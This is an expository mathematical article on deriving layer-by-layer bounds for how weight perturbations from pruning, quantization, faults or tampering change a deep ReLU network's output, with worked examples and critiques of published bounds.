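# How small weight changes in a deep ReLU network affect its output, and how layer-by-layer bounds are derived

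## Deep ReLU networks, weight changes and the norms that measure them

A deep neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and passes the new list to the next layer. In a ReLU network, the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights seldom stay exactly as training left them, because engineers delete some and store the rest with fewer digits, and the memory chips that hold them occasionally fail. A change in one layer's weights alters the input to every later layer, and therefore the output. The usual way to bound the change in the output is to derive an inequality, one layer at a time, that gives an upper limit based on the size of the weight changes.

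The effect of weight changes on a network's output matters in otherwise largely unrelated fields. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, needed a bound on this effect to explain why trained networks do well on data they have not seen. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, asked how many weights can be removed from a network that steers a robot before its commands change too much. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, studied the reverse problem of finding the smallest weight change that makes a network give a different answer.

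### The network and the question

Call the input vector x and set h_0 = x. A network with L layers computes, for each layer l from 1 to L−1,

z_l = W_l h_(l-1), then h_l = ReLU(z_l), where ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) acts on each entry,

and it finishes with z_L = W_L h_(L-1), which is the output. W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, z_l is the pre-activation and h_l is the activation. The last layer has no rectifier, so h_L simply means z_L. In a classifier the output holds one score per class, and the highest score decides. As a small example, let W_1 have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and let x = (1, −1). Then z_1 = (3, −1) and h_1 = (3, 0).

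Sources define essentially the same network but use different conventions. The definition in Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) also ends in a layer without a rectifier, but it numbers the matrices from zero and uses L to count only the hidden layers, so a network of "depth L" has L+1 matrices. Shamrai puts a rectifier after the last layer too. This does not invalidate an upper bound, because a rectifier never increases the distance between two vectors.

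Most networks also add a bias vector b_l, so that z_l = W_l h_(l-1) + b_l. If the weights change and the biases do not, b_l appears in both the original and the changed pre-activation and cancels when one subtracts them. Biases still affect the result indirectly by changing the size of the activations. For example, a zero input to a network without biases produces zeros at every layer, so no weight change can affect the output, whereas biases can produce nonzero activations for the changed weights to act on. Shamrai includes biases, which add one term to his bound for each bias vector before the pruned layer. If a bias itself changes, one can attach it to W_l as an extra column, append a 1 to h_(l-1), and treat the change as part of the weight change. Omitting biases from the formulas therefore loses little, and most authors do so.

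Suppose each W_l changes to W_l + U_l, where the matrix U_l is the weight perturbation of layer l and is zero if that layer is unchanged. The changed network computes the vectors ĥ_l and ẑ_l from the same x. The output error is ẑ_L − z_L, and the question is how long this vector can be if each U_l is small.

A bound on the output change can hold for one fixed input x, in which case it may use the activations that x produces, or it can hold for every input of length at most B. The second kind requires some limit on the inputs because, in a ReLU network without biases, doubling x doubles both the output and the output error, so no finite bound covers all inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues work with all inputs of length at most B, while Petersen and Zech take all inputs whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Shamrai gives both kinds, first a constant for one state of the robot and then the largest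 such constant over all its states. A safety guarantee requires the bound over all inputs in the set, but the bound for a single input is never larger and can be much smaller for a typical input.

### Where weight changes come from

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero to save memory and arithmetic, so U_l holds the negatives of the deleted weights and zeros everywhere else. Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest point on a coarser grid. If the grid covers the range of the weights, no entry of U_l exceeds half the grid spacing in magnitude. Low-rank compression writes W_l as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest, and keeps only the first few, so U_l is minus the sum of the rest. A hardware fault can leave a weight stuck at zero, which has the same effect as pruning it. Training also changes the weights, since each step of gradient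 descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from every W_l.

The remaining source of weight changes is deliberate tampering. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in a graphics processor's memory by activating neighbouring rows of memory cells very rapidly, a technique known as Rowhammer. The size of the resulting change depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.01 in the common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by less than 0.00001, while flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655. Lin and colleagues flipped exponent bits, and a single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percent. A bound for small perturbations is not useful in that case, even though only one weight out of millions changed.

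A weight perturbation can enter a network at every layer, whereas an input perturbation changes only the data fed into the first layer and then passes through unchanged layers. At layer l, a weight change U_l adds U_l h_(l-1), which grows with the activation h_(l-1), and it also changes the matrix that carries earlier errors forward. Two bounds in Petersen and Zech reflect this difference. Their bound for input changes depends only on the distance between the two inputs, however large the inputs are, but their bound for weight changes requires the inputs to stay inside a fixed box.

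Robustness to input perturbations does not imply robustness to weight perturbations, so a guarantee for input perturbations can't replace one for weight perturbations. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a three-layer convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, made this network more robust to altered inputs but more sensitive to weights stuck at zero. Perhaps surprisingly, pruning did not make it significantly more sensitive to these faults. The network is tiny and results varied a lot between runs at intermediate fault rates, so little can be concluded from the size of the effect.

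### Two norms for a matrix

To say that U_l is small, we need a single number that measures the size of a matrix. The natural measure for a vector x is its length ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Matrices have two common measures, and most of the differences between published bounds come from the choice between them.

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix written as one long vector. For the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), it is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, about 7.07.

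The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The same W sends (1, 0) to (3, 4), which is 5 times as long. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is √45 ≈ 6.71 times as long, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long. W stretches vectors the most along (1, 1) and the least along (1, −1), so √45 and √5 are its singular values, and the larger is the spectral norm. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which here has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5.

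The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm (45 + 5 = 50), and this gives the relation between the two norms. The largest squared singular value cannot exceed the sum of all of them, and the sum cannot exceed the largest one times the number of nonzero ones, which is the rank. Hence, as Brown University's *Matrix Norms* also states,

‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖_F ≤ √rank(W) · ‖W‖₂.

For the example, this gives 6.71 ≤ 7.07 ≤ 9.49. The two norms are equal when the rank is one and differ most when all the singular values are equal, as in the identity matrix. The identity matrix doesn't change the length of any vector, so its spectral norm is 1. Its Frobenius norm is √n for an n-by-n matrix (Nicholas Higham, *What Is a Matrix Norm?*, 2021), or about 31.6 for a layer of a thousand neurons.

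How much the choice of norm matters depends on the source of the weight change. Deleting one weight gives a U_l of rank one, whose spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. Rounding spreads small errors over the whole matrix, which makes the Frobenius norm much larger than the spectral norm. A rough model of rounding is independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every weight. Neyshabur and colleagues bound the spectral norm of this noise with a standard result on random matrices. In a network of d layers with h neurons each, the probability is at least 1/2 that every layer's perturbation has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h ln(4dh)). For ten layers of a thousand neurons, this bound is about 146σ. The Frobenius norm of each perturbation is close to 1000σ, nearly seven times the bound.

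The derivations need two more inequalities. The first limits how long Wx can be:

‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖x‖ ≤ ‖W‖_F ‖x‖.

The left half restates the definition of the spectral norm, and the right half follows from the comparison above. We can also prove the Frobenius version without singular values. Each entry of Wx is the dot product of a row of W with x, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its absolute value is at most the length of that row times the length of x. Squaring and adding over the rows gives the result. The same reasoning shows that, in either norm, the norm of AB is at most the norm of A times the norm of B.

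The second is the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. It holds for vectors and for both matrix norms, so the norm of W_l + U_l is at most the norm of W_l plus the norm of U_l. We can therefore split an error into parts, bound each part and add the bounds. This step also introduces much of the slack in the final bound, because errors that point in opposite directions partly cancel and the inequality doesn't account for that.

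Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the matrix it changes, so many results use the relative perturbation, the norm of U_l divided by the norm of W_l. Neyshabur and colleagues require this ratio, in spectral norms, to be at most 1/L in every layer, which is 0.1 for a ten-layer network. Setting the 3 in the example matrix to zero gives a ratio of 3/6.71, or about 0.45, which meets the condition only if the network has at most two layers.

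### Bounds, estimates and measurements

An upper bound is a number the error cannot exceed. An estimate is a number the error should be close to, whether above or below it. A measurement is the error observed for particular inputs and a particular weight change. Papers on weight perturbations use all three, sometimes in one table, and it isn't always obvious which is which.

A two-layer network with one neuron per layer shows the difference between the measured error, a first-order estimate and an upper bound. Let both weights be 2 and the input 1, so that the output is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising both weights to 2.1 gives an output of 4.41, so the measured error is 0.41. A first-order estimate adds the effects of changing each weight alone, 0.1 × 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. This is less than the measured error, so the estimate is not an upper bound. An upper bound for any changes of at most 0.1 must also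 include the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which brings it to 0.41. This bound equals the error here, but if both weights fell to 1.9 instead, the error would be 0.39 and the bound would be slightly too large.

Shamrai makes this mistake when extending a pruning bound from one layer to several. His single-layer bound is sound, but for several pruned layers he adds up such bounds, each computed with the norms of the unpruned matrices. For the small network above, the sum is 0.4, which is less than the actual error of 0.41. The proof changes one layer at a time, so after the first change it needs the norms of the partly pruned network. These can be larger than the original norms, because pruning can increase a matrix's spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm 1.41, and replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62. The formula for several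 layers is therefore stated as an upper bound but is reliable only to first order, when products of perturbations are negligible.

Evans and Tanner combine all three kinds of number in one experiment. They prove that a network's answer cannot change unless the weight perturbation exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights move. They could not compute this constant exactly for a large image classifier, so they estimated it from the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. They then pruned the network step by step and recorded when the answer changed. The theorem is a bound and the recorded change is a measurement, but the threshold for this network is an estimate, because derivatives at one setting of the weights do not limit how fast the scores change at another. Evans and Tanner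 describe the threshold as provable under their assumptions, and the crucial assumption is that the estimated constant really is an upper limit.

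## How an error passes from one layer to the next

When the weights of several layers change, a later layer's activations differ from the original ones because its own weights are different and because its input already contains an error from the layers before it. To bound the output error, one bounds these two contributions separately at a single layer, then repeats the step up to the last layer. Besides the norm inequalities above, the argument requires only a few properties of the rectifier.

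### Properties of the rectifier

The rectifier sends zero to zero, because max(0, 0) = 0. It is also subadditive, which means that for any numbers a and b

ReLU(a + b) ≤ ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

Since a ≤ ReLU(a) and b ≤ ReLU(b), a + b is at most ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). That sum is also at least 0. ReLU(a + b) is the larger of a + b and 0, so it is at most ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

The derivations mostly use a consequence of subadditivity:

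|ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|.

*Net-Trim* (Aghasi, Abdi and colleagues, 2016), a paper on pruning networks layer by layer, proves that |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b| by writing a as b + (a − b). Subadditivity gives ReLU(a) ≤ ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b), and ReLU(a − b) is at most |a − b|, so ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) ≤ |a − b|. Exchanging a and b gives the same limit on ReLU(b) − ReLU(a). Functions with this property are called 1-Lipschitz, meaning they never increase the distance between two numbers. For vectors, squaring the inequality for each entry and summing gives ‖ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖. Since ReLU(0) = 0, setting b = 0 gives ‖ReLU(a)‖ ≤ ‖a‖.

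The rectifier is also positively homogeneous: ReLU(ca) = c ReLU(a) for every c above 0, because multiplying both a and 0 by a positive number multiplies their maximum by the same number. This fails for negative c, since ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1. Homogeneity lets one double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing the output, though the error recursion does not need this property. Aghasi and colleagues use it to scale every weight matrix so that its absolute entries add up to 1, and Neyshabur and colleagues use it to give all layers the same spectral norm.

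Because ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, an error does not grow when it passes from the pre-activations to the activations. An activation function with a larger Lipschitz constant C multiplies the bound by an extra factor of C at every layer, and Petersen and Zech include such a factor in their theorem. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, has a maximum slope of about 1.13, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4 over ten layers. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no Lipschitz constant. Moving its input from −0.001 to 0.001 changes its output by 1, so no bound proportional to the weight change is possible.

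The bound on the length of the activations requires the activation function to send 0 to 0. The sigmoid function sends 0 to 1/2, so a layer of n sigmoid neurons has an activation vector of length √n/2 even when all its pre-activations are zero. The recursion still holds for a sigmoid network, but one has to either measure the activations or add √n/2 to the bound on their length. Subadditivity is used only to prove the Lipschitz property. The hyperbolic tangent isn't subadditive, but its slope lies between 0 and 1 and it sends 0 to 0, so everything below except rescaling applies to it too.

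*SiPPing Neural Networks* (Baykal, Liebenwein et al., 2019) derives a pruning guarantee for every activation function that acts on each entry separately and is 1-Lipschitz. It says that any common activation function qualifies, but GELU does not. Its proof outline also states that a bound on the relative error of the pre-activations carries over to the activations. This does not follow from the Lipschitz property, because ReLU never lengthens an error but can shorten the vector much more than it shortens the error. For example, if the pre-activation changes from (1, −10) to (1.5, −10), the error is 5 percent of the original vector's length. After ReLU, the vector changes from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), and the error is 50 percent.

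### Splitting the error at one layer

Consider layer l+1 and drop the indices for a moment. Let W be its weight matrix, U its weight perturbation, h the original activation of layer l and ĥ the perturbed one. The pre-activation of layer l+1 changes from Wh to (W + U)ĥ, and there are two ways to split the difference:

(W + U)ĥ − Wh = (W + U)(ĥ − h) + Uh

(W + U)ĥ − Wh = W(ĥ − h) + Uĥ

Multiplying out the right-hand sides confirms that both splits are exact. In each, the term with ĥ − h comes from the inherited error and the other term is new at this layer. The splits differ only in where they put U(ĥ − h), the effect of this layer's weight change on the inherited error. In the split with Uh, it is part of the inherited term, so the perturbed matrix W + U multiplies ĥ − h. In the split with Uĥ, it is part of the new term, which therefore depends on the perturbed activation.

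Neyshabur and colleagues use the split with Uh. With this split, a single run of the original network on x gives every activation the bound requires, whatever the weight change. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses the split with Uĥ, which keeps the original matrices in the amplification factor but requires some limit on the perturbed activations.

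One can also split the error after the rectifier instead of before it. Let h̃ = ReLU((W + U)h) be the output of the changed layer when its input is still the original one. The accumulated error is then

(ReLU((W + U)ĥ) − h̃) + (h̃ − ReLU(Wh)).

Here h̃ − ReLU(Wh) is exactly the layer error, and by the Lipschitz property the rest has length at most ‖W + U‖ ‖ĥ − h‖. Aghasi and colleagues prove their result this way. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong, Chen and Pan, 2017) uses the same argument, and chooses the weights to prune from second derivatives of each layer's error. This form suits pruning because the layer error is easy to measure by running the layer on the same training inputs with its old and pruned weights and comparing the outputs. The layer error is never longer than Uh and can be much shorter, since neurons that stay off output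 zero however their inputs change.

### The recursion

Let e_l = ‖ĥ_l − h_l‖ be the length of the accumulated error after layer l. Both networks receive the same x, so e_0 = 0. The matrix norm can be the spectral or the Frobenius norm, because both satisfy the required inequalities.

Start from the split with Uh. By the Lipschitz property, e_(l+1) is at most the length of the error in the pre-activations. The triangle inequality limits this length to ‖(W + U)(ĥ − h)‖ + ‖Uh‖. Applying the norm inequalities to both terms and restoring the indices gives

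e_(l+1) ≤ (‖W_(l+1)‖ + ‖U_(l+1)‖) e_l + ‖U_(l+1)‖ ‖h_l‖.

At the last layer, which has no rectifier, the inequality holds without the Lipschitz step.

The condition ReLU(0) = 0, unused so far, is needed to replace ‖h_l‖, which depends on the input, with a bound computed from the weights and ‖x‖. Since ‖h_l‖ ≤ ‖z_l‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖ ‖h_(l-1)‖, repeating the step down to the input gives ‖h_l‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖ ⋯ ‖W_1‖ ‖x‖. Neyshabur and colleagues write their recursion for the pre-activations instead of the activations, so they use ReLU(0) = 0 inside the recursion, to replace ‖h_l‖ with ‖z_l‖.

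The split with Uĥ leads to a second recursion in the same way:

e_(l+1) ≤ ‖W_(l+1)‖ e_l + ‖U_(l+1)‖ ‖ĥ_l‖.

For the same e_l, its right-hand side is never larger than that of the first recursion with ‖W‖ + ‖U‖ in place of ‖W + U‖, because ‖ĥ_l‖ is at most ‖h_l‖ + e_l. If the first recursion uses ‖W + U‖ itself, it can give the smaller bound when pruning reduces the matrix's norm, which it often does.

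The second recursion is only as reliable as the limit on ‖ĥ_l‖, and Tsai and colleagues make a mistake in deriving that limit. They allow every weight of layer l to move by up to ε_l and look for the change that maximises the sum of the activations. They raise every weight after the first layer by the full ε_l, because activations are never negative. This is correct for one layer with a fixed input, but it can fail across several layers, because larger activations can reduce the output of a later layer with negative weights.

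A small network can exceed the bound in the theorem for changes in all layers. Its input is 1, its first layer has two neurons with weights 1 and 1, and its second layer has one neuron with weights −2 and 3. Each weight can change by up to 0.1. Raising them all by 0.1 gives activations of 1.1 and 1.1 in the first layer and −1.9 × 1.1 + 3.1 × 1.1 = 1.32 in the second. Lowering the first neuron's weight to 0.9 instead gives −1.9 × 0.9 + 3.1 × 1.1 = 1.70. If a last layer has two classes that both have weight 1, their scores are equal. Changing these weights to 1.1 and 0.9 separates the scores by 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.34, but the theorem's bound is only 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.26. Replacing every weight with its absolute value plus ε_l would give a valid but loose limit on the activations, which in this network is 5.72 instead of 1.70.

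### Unrolling the recursion

Substituting the recursion into itself turns it into a sum. For three layers, write a_l for ‖W_l‖ + ‖U_l‖ and n_l for ‖U_l‖ ‖h_(l-1)‖. Then

e_1 ≤ n_1

e_2 ≤ a_2 n_1 + n_2

e_3 ≤ a_3 a_2 n_1 + a_3 n_2 + n_3.

The pattern continues, and for L layers the output error satisfies

‖ẑ_L − z_L‖ ≤ Σ_k (‖W_L‖ + ‖U_L‖) ⋯ (‖W_(k+1)‖ + ‖U_(k+1)‖) · ‖U_k‖ ‖h_(k-1)‖,

where k runs from 1 to L and the product is 1 when k = L. Each layer contributes one term, which consists of a limit on its layer error, ‖U_k‖ ‖h_(k-1)‖, and an amplification factor for all later layers. The split with Uĥ gives the same sum with ‖ĥ_(k-1)‖ in place of ‖h_(k-1)‖ and without the norms of U in the amplification factor. Dong and colleagues arrive at a sum of this kind for pruned networks, with measures of each layer's own pruning error and the Frobenius norms of the pruned matrices.

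The amplification factor can be any upper limit on how much the later layers, taken together, lengthen an error. The product of norms is the easiest such limit to compute. Baykal and colleagues instead use a "layer condition number", which relates the relative error at one layer to the relative error it causes in the output. Their bound multiplies each layer's relative error by that layer's condition number and adds the results.

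The sum becomes much simpler when only layer k changes. The layers before it compute the same activations as before, so there is no inherited error at layer k. The layers after it keep their original weights. The two splits then agree, and

‖ẑ_L − z_L‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W_(k+1)‖ ‖U_k‖ ‖h_(k-1)‖.

Tsai and colleagues prove a version of this for the difference between two class scores. The mistake described above doesn't affect their version, because it uses only the original activations. They measure an error by its largest entry, so they measure a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute weights. If only the last layer changes, their limit is 2ε times the sum of the activations in the layer before. The factor of 2 arises because the weights of one class can all rise by ε while those of the other class fall by ε.

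Replacing ‖h_(k-1)‖ with its upper bound ‖W_(k-1)‖ ⋯ ‖W_1‖ ‖x‖ gives a coarser bound in which the position of the changed layer makes no difference. A change in an earlier layer is multiplied by the norms of more later layers, but the activation it acts on has passed through fewer layers. For every k, the bound is ‖U_k‖ times the norms of all the other layers and the length of x. Only the relative perturbation ‖U_k‖/‖W_k‖ therefore distinguishes one layer from another, which is why relative perturbations appear in the spectral-norm lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues.

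### Changing one layer at a time

The same sums follow from an argument without a recursion. Let f_k be the output when layers 1 to k have their perturbed weights and the later layers still have their original ones. Then f_0 is the original output, f_L is the fully perturbed output, and

f_L − f_0 = (f_1 − f_0) + (f_2 − f_1) + ⋯ + (f_L − f_(L-1)),

because all the intermediate outputs cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The networks that produce f_(k-1) and f_k differ only in layer k, so the bound for a single changed layer applies to each difference. Layer k receives the perturbed activation ĥ_(k-1) and the later layers have their original weights, so the difference has length at most ‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W_(k+1)‖ ‖U_k‖ ‖ĥ_(k-1)‖. Adding these limits gives the sum from the split with Uĥ.

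If we perturb the layers from last to first, layer k receives its original activation, and all later layers already have their perturbed weights. This order gives the sum from the split with Uh, so choosing a split amounts to choosing the order in which the layers change. Shamrai's formula for several pruned layers can fail as an upper bound because it uses original activations and original norms in every term, which no order of replacement gives.

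Petersen and Zech change one weight at a time, so their sum has as many terms as the network has parameters. In every intermediate network, each parameter has either its original or its perturbed value. If no parameter of the two networks exceeds B in magnitude, the same is true of all the networks in between, and a single estimate covers every term. For a ReLU network with H hidden layers, at most d neurons in any layer (counting the input and the output as layers) and p parameters including biases, the output changes by at most

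(2Bd)^H · p · δ

when no parameter changes by more than δ, provided that B is at least 1 and the entries of the input lie between −1 and 1. The formula needs nothing about the individual weight matrices except the size of their largest entry. It is very loose as a result, as the next example shows.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Its weights and input are

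W_1 with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 1)

W_2 with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5)

W_3 = (1, 2)

x = (2, 1).

The first layer has pre-activations z_1 = (2 − 1, 1 + 1) = (1, 2). Both are positive, so h_1 = (1, 2). The second layer has z_2 = (1 − 2, 0.5 + 1) = (−1, 1.5), which the ReLU maps to h_2 = (0, 1.5). The output is 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Adding 0.1 to the top-left weight of W_1 changes the first layer's output to (1.2, 2). The second layer then has pre-activations (−0.8, 1.6) and activations (0, 1.6), and the network's output is 3.2, an error of 0.20.

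For the bound, U_1 has a single nonzero entry of 0.1, so its norm is 0.1. The input has length √5, or about 2.24. The singular values of W_2 are √2 and √0.5, so its spectral norm is about 1.41. The spectral norm of W_3, which has only one row, is the length of that row, √5. The bound is

0.1 × 2.24 × 1.41 × 2.24 ≈ 0.71,

about three and a half times the actual error. With Frobenius norms only the factor for W_2 changes, to 1.58, and the bound rises to 0.79.

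Comparing the factor the bound assumes at each step with the factor by which the vector's length actually changes shows where the excess comes from.

| Step | Factor in the bound | Actual factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_1 multiplies x | 0.100 | 0.089 | 1.12 |
| Rectifiers of layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W_2 multiplies the error | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Rectifiers of layer 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| W_3 multiplies the error | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
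| All steps together | 0.316 | 0.089 | 3.54 |

The largest part comes from the rectifiers of layer 2. The error reaches them as (0.2, 0.1), but the first neuron is off both before and after the change, so only (0, 0.1) continues. If both neurons had been on, the output would have changed by 0.4.

Treating layers 2 and 3 together gives a tighter bound. When both neurons of layer 2 are on, the two layers multiply h_1 by W_3W_2 = (2, 0), which has length 2. No other combination of on and off neurons gives a longer vector, so the two layers can lengthen an error by at most a factor of 2. Using this factor instead of the product of their norms, 3.16, lowers the bound from 0.71 to 0.45.

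The parameter-by-parameter formula gives a far looser bound. It covers only inputs with entries between −1 and 1, so we halve the input to (1, 0.5), which also halves the output error to 0.1 and the spectral-norm bound to 0.35. The network has two hidden layers, at most two neurons per layer, a largest weight of 2, and 15 parameters, counting the zero biases. The formula gives (2 × 2 × 2)² × 15 × 0.1 = 96. The factor of 15 comes from assuming that every parameter may change by 0.1, but even a single term of the sum is 6.4.

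A fairer test compares a worst-case bound with the effect of the most harmful change instead of one particular change. For the same input x = (2, 1), let every weight of W_1 move by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each entry of the first layer's error can then reach 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The first neuron of layer 2 stays off for all these changes, and the output error is at most 0.6. The spectral norm of U_1 is at most 0.2, which gives a bound of 1.41. The row-sum bound that Tsai and colleagues use is 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8. Both bounds are still too large by a factor of more than two.

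### When the inequalities are equalities

The two sides of the inequality ‖Uh‖ ≤ ‖U‖ ‖h‖ are equal only if h points in a direction that U stretches the most. A change in one weight acts on only one entry of h, so the two sides are equal only if all the other entries are zero. In the example, they would be equal for an input of the same length whose second entry is zero. The same condition applies to the inherited error and the matrix that multiplies it. The inequality is strict there too, because W_2 stretches vectors the most along (1, −1), while the error in h_1 points along (1, 0).

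The Lipschitz inequality is exact for a neuron whose pre-activation is at least zero both before and after the change. If the neuron is off both times, its error disappears. If it switches, part of the error remains. For example, a pre-activation that moves from −0.3 to 0.5 changes by 0.8, but the activation changes by only 0.5. A weight change can also have no effect on the output. Adding 0.1 to the top-left weight of W_2 in the example moves the first pre-activation of layer 2 from −1 to −0.9, so the neuron stays off and the output remains 3, while the bound on the output change is 0.1 × 2.24 × 2.24 = 0.5.

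This protection ends once a change is large enough to switch the neuron on. Suppose the top-left weight of W_1 rises by t instead of 0.1. The output rises by 2t as long as t is at most 0.5. Beyond that point, the first neuron of layer 2 is on and the output rises by 4t − 1. At t = 1 the output error is 3 and the bound is 7.07, so the bound is 2.4 times the error, compared with 3.5 times for the increase of 0.1. If the weight falls instead, the first neuron of layer 1 switches off at t = −0.5, and the output stays at 2 for any larger reduction. The bound grows in proportion to |t| whether the weight rises or falls.

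The triangle inequality is exact only if the inherited and new parts of the error point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, they can cancel completely. If we raise the top-left weight of W_1 by 0.1 as before and also lower the second weight of W_3 from 2 to 1.875, the output is 1.875 × 1.6 = 3, the same as in the original network. The split with Uh gives 1.875 × 0.1 − 0.125 × 1.5 = 0.1875 − 0.1875 = 0, and the split with Uĥ gives 2 × 0.1 − 0.125 × 1.6 = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

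Both recursions add the parts where they should subtract them. The recursion with Uh gives a bound of 0.93 and the one with Uĥ gives 0.91. The perturbed W_3 has norm 2.125, less than the original 2.24, and using this norm directly in the recursion with Uh lowers its bound to 0.86, below the bound from Uĥ. If the weight of W_3 had risen by 0.125 instead, the output error would have been 0.4 and the recursion with Uĥ would have given the smaller bound, so neither split is better in every case.

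Errors can also be made to cancel deliberately. In one version of Net-Trim, Aghasi and colleagues prune the layers in order, giving each layer the activations of the already pruned layers as its input. They require the layer's output to stay close to the original, so the new weights can offset part of the error from earlier layers. On small networks that classify points on two spirals, this version left fewer weights than pruning each layer independently for the same output error.

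The bound equals the output error only if every inequality is exact at once, and conditions on the individual matrices don't ensure this. Tsai and colleagues describe a case in which the last two inequalities of a three-layer derivation become exact. In that case, all the last-layer weights are positive, those of one class exceed those of the other in every entry, and all rows of W_2 have the same sum of absolute weights. A matrix W_2 with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) meets the condition on the rows. But the effect on the first neuron of layer 2 is greatest when the errors in the two entries of h_1 have opposite signs, and the effect on the second is greatest when they have the same sign, so no single error maximizes both.

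There are nevertheless networks for which the bound is exact at any depth. The simplest have one neuron per layer, a positive input, positive weights w_l and positive changes u_l. Every neuron stays on and every part of the error has the same sign. The output error is

x · ((w_1 + u_1) ⋯ (w_L + u_L) − w_1 ⋯ w_L),

and the unrolled sum from the split with Uh adds up to exactly this number. Wider networks behave in the same way if all the weights within a layer are equal and positive, all of them rise by the same amount, and all the entries of the input are equal and positive. A bound that uses only the norms of the weights and of their changes, together with the length of the input, therefore cannot be smaller than this one. Any improvement has to come from further information about the network or the input, such as which neurons are on.

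## Adding up layer errors with Frobenius norms

Two papers on pruning used the layer-by-layer argument to bound the output error of a whole network. In November 2016, Aghasi and colleagues presented Net-Trim, with a theorem that bounds the output error by a plain sum of layer errors. In May 2017, Dong and colleagues adapted the theorem's proof for their own method, Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon, and got a sum in which Frobenius norms multiply every term except the last. The second bound looks far worse than the first mostly because the two papers measure errors in different units.

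Both papers measure errors over a training set instead of a single input. Let H_l be the matrix whose columns are the activations of layer l for each of the n training samples, and let Ŵ_l = W_l + U_l be the pruned weight matrix. Let Ĥ_l hold the activations when all layers up to l are pruned, and let H̃_l = ReLU(Ŵ_l H_(l-1)) hold them when only layer l is pruned. Then ‖H̃_l − H_l‖_F is the layer error over the training set, and ‖Ĥ_l − H_l‖_F is the accumulated error. A squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns, so the inequalities for single vectors also hold for these matrices.

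### Net-Trim

For each layer, Net-Trim looks for the weight matrix with the smallest sum of absolute values that keeps the layer's output within a tolerance τ_l of the original. Minimising this sum tends to make many weights exactly zero, and is much easier than minimising the number of nonzero weights.

The natural constraint is ‖ReLU(Ŵ_l H_(l-1)) − H_l‖_F ≤ τ_l. It is not convex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution far from the best one. Aghasi and colleagues replace it with two convex conditions. Wherever a neuron was on for a training sample, its new pre-activation must be close to its old activation, with the squared differences over all such cases adding up to at most τ_l². Wherever a neuron was off, its new pre-activation must be zero or negative.

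Any matrix that meets these conditions also meets the original constraint. A neuron that was off stays off, so it contributes no error. If a neuron was on and stays on, its activation changes by exactly the difference that the first condition limits. If it was on with activation y and its new pre-activation is a negative number −c, its activation drops to 0. The error is y, which is less than the difference y + c that counts towards the tolerance. The conditions exclude some harmless matrices, because they don't allow a neuron that was off to turn on even slightly for any training sample.

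For the theorem, Aghasi and colleagues scale every weight matrix so that its absolute entries add up to 1. If one then prunes each layer separately with tolerance τ_l, the output error satisfies

‖Ĥ_L − H_L‖_F ≤ τ_1 + τ_2 + ⋯ + τ_L.

With the same tolerance τ in every layer, the bound is Lτ, so it grows only in proportion to the depth.

The proof splits the accumulated error after the rectifier, as in the previous section. One part is the layer error, which is at most τ_l. The other is at most ‖Ŵ_l‖_F times the accumulated error of the layer before. A product of norms would normally build up here, but in the scaled network each of these norms is at most 1:

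‖Ŵ_l‖_F ≤ sum of the absolute entries of Ŵ_l ≤ sum of the absolute entries of W_l = 1.

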